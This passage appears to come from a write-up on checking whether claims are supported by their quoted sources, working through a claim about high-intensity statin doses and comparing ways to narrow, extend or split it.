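The 50% figure is a borderline case. Another answer in the same study describes moderate-intensity statin treatment as lowering LDL cholesterol by 30–49%, so "high-intensity" probably means at least 50%. A cardiologist would know this and might consider the figure supported by the quotation, but a patient couldn't tell from the quotation alone.

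For the third step, the writer would open the guideline. The doses are probably there, since the search found the missing evidence for 328 of glm-5.2's 344 claims with additions. The writer should also look for limits, such as patients who need a lower dose or shouldn't take these drugs. This check matters even when the quotation covers every point, as with the contraindications to aspirin.

The fourth step shows little wrong here. The claim is about patients at high risk and the quotation covers those at high or very high risk, so the claim doesn't widen the group. It also keeps the quotation's "can" and "preferred". That leaves the doses, the figure and the reason implied by the claim's "as".

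The writer then has three possible repairs:

- **Narrow the claim.** "Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin can greatly reduce LDL cholesterol and are preferred for patients at high ASCVD risk." The existing quotation supports this, but a nurse who needs the doses would have to look them up.
- **Extend the quotation.** The writer keeps the numbers and adds a second passage that contains them. The "as" should still become "and", unless the guideline gives the size of the reduction as the reason for the preference.
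- **Split the sentence.** "Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin are preferred for patients at high ASCVD risk. At doses of 40–80 mg and 20–40 mg, respectively, they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%." Each sentence gets its own quotation.

Splitting the sentence seems best here because it keeps the useful numbers, removes the unsupported reason and lets a reader check one sentence at a time. If the guideline did not contain the doses, the writer could delete the second sentence without changing the first.

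The writer should also be able to point to words in the source that support any added caveat. Without a supporting passage, "Some patients may not tolerate these doses" would be another claim added to the source, even though it sounds responsible.
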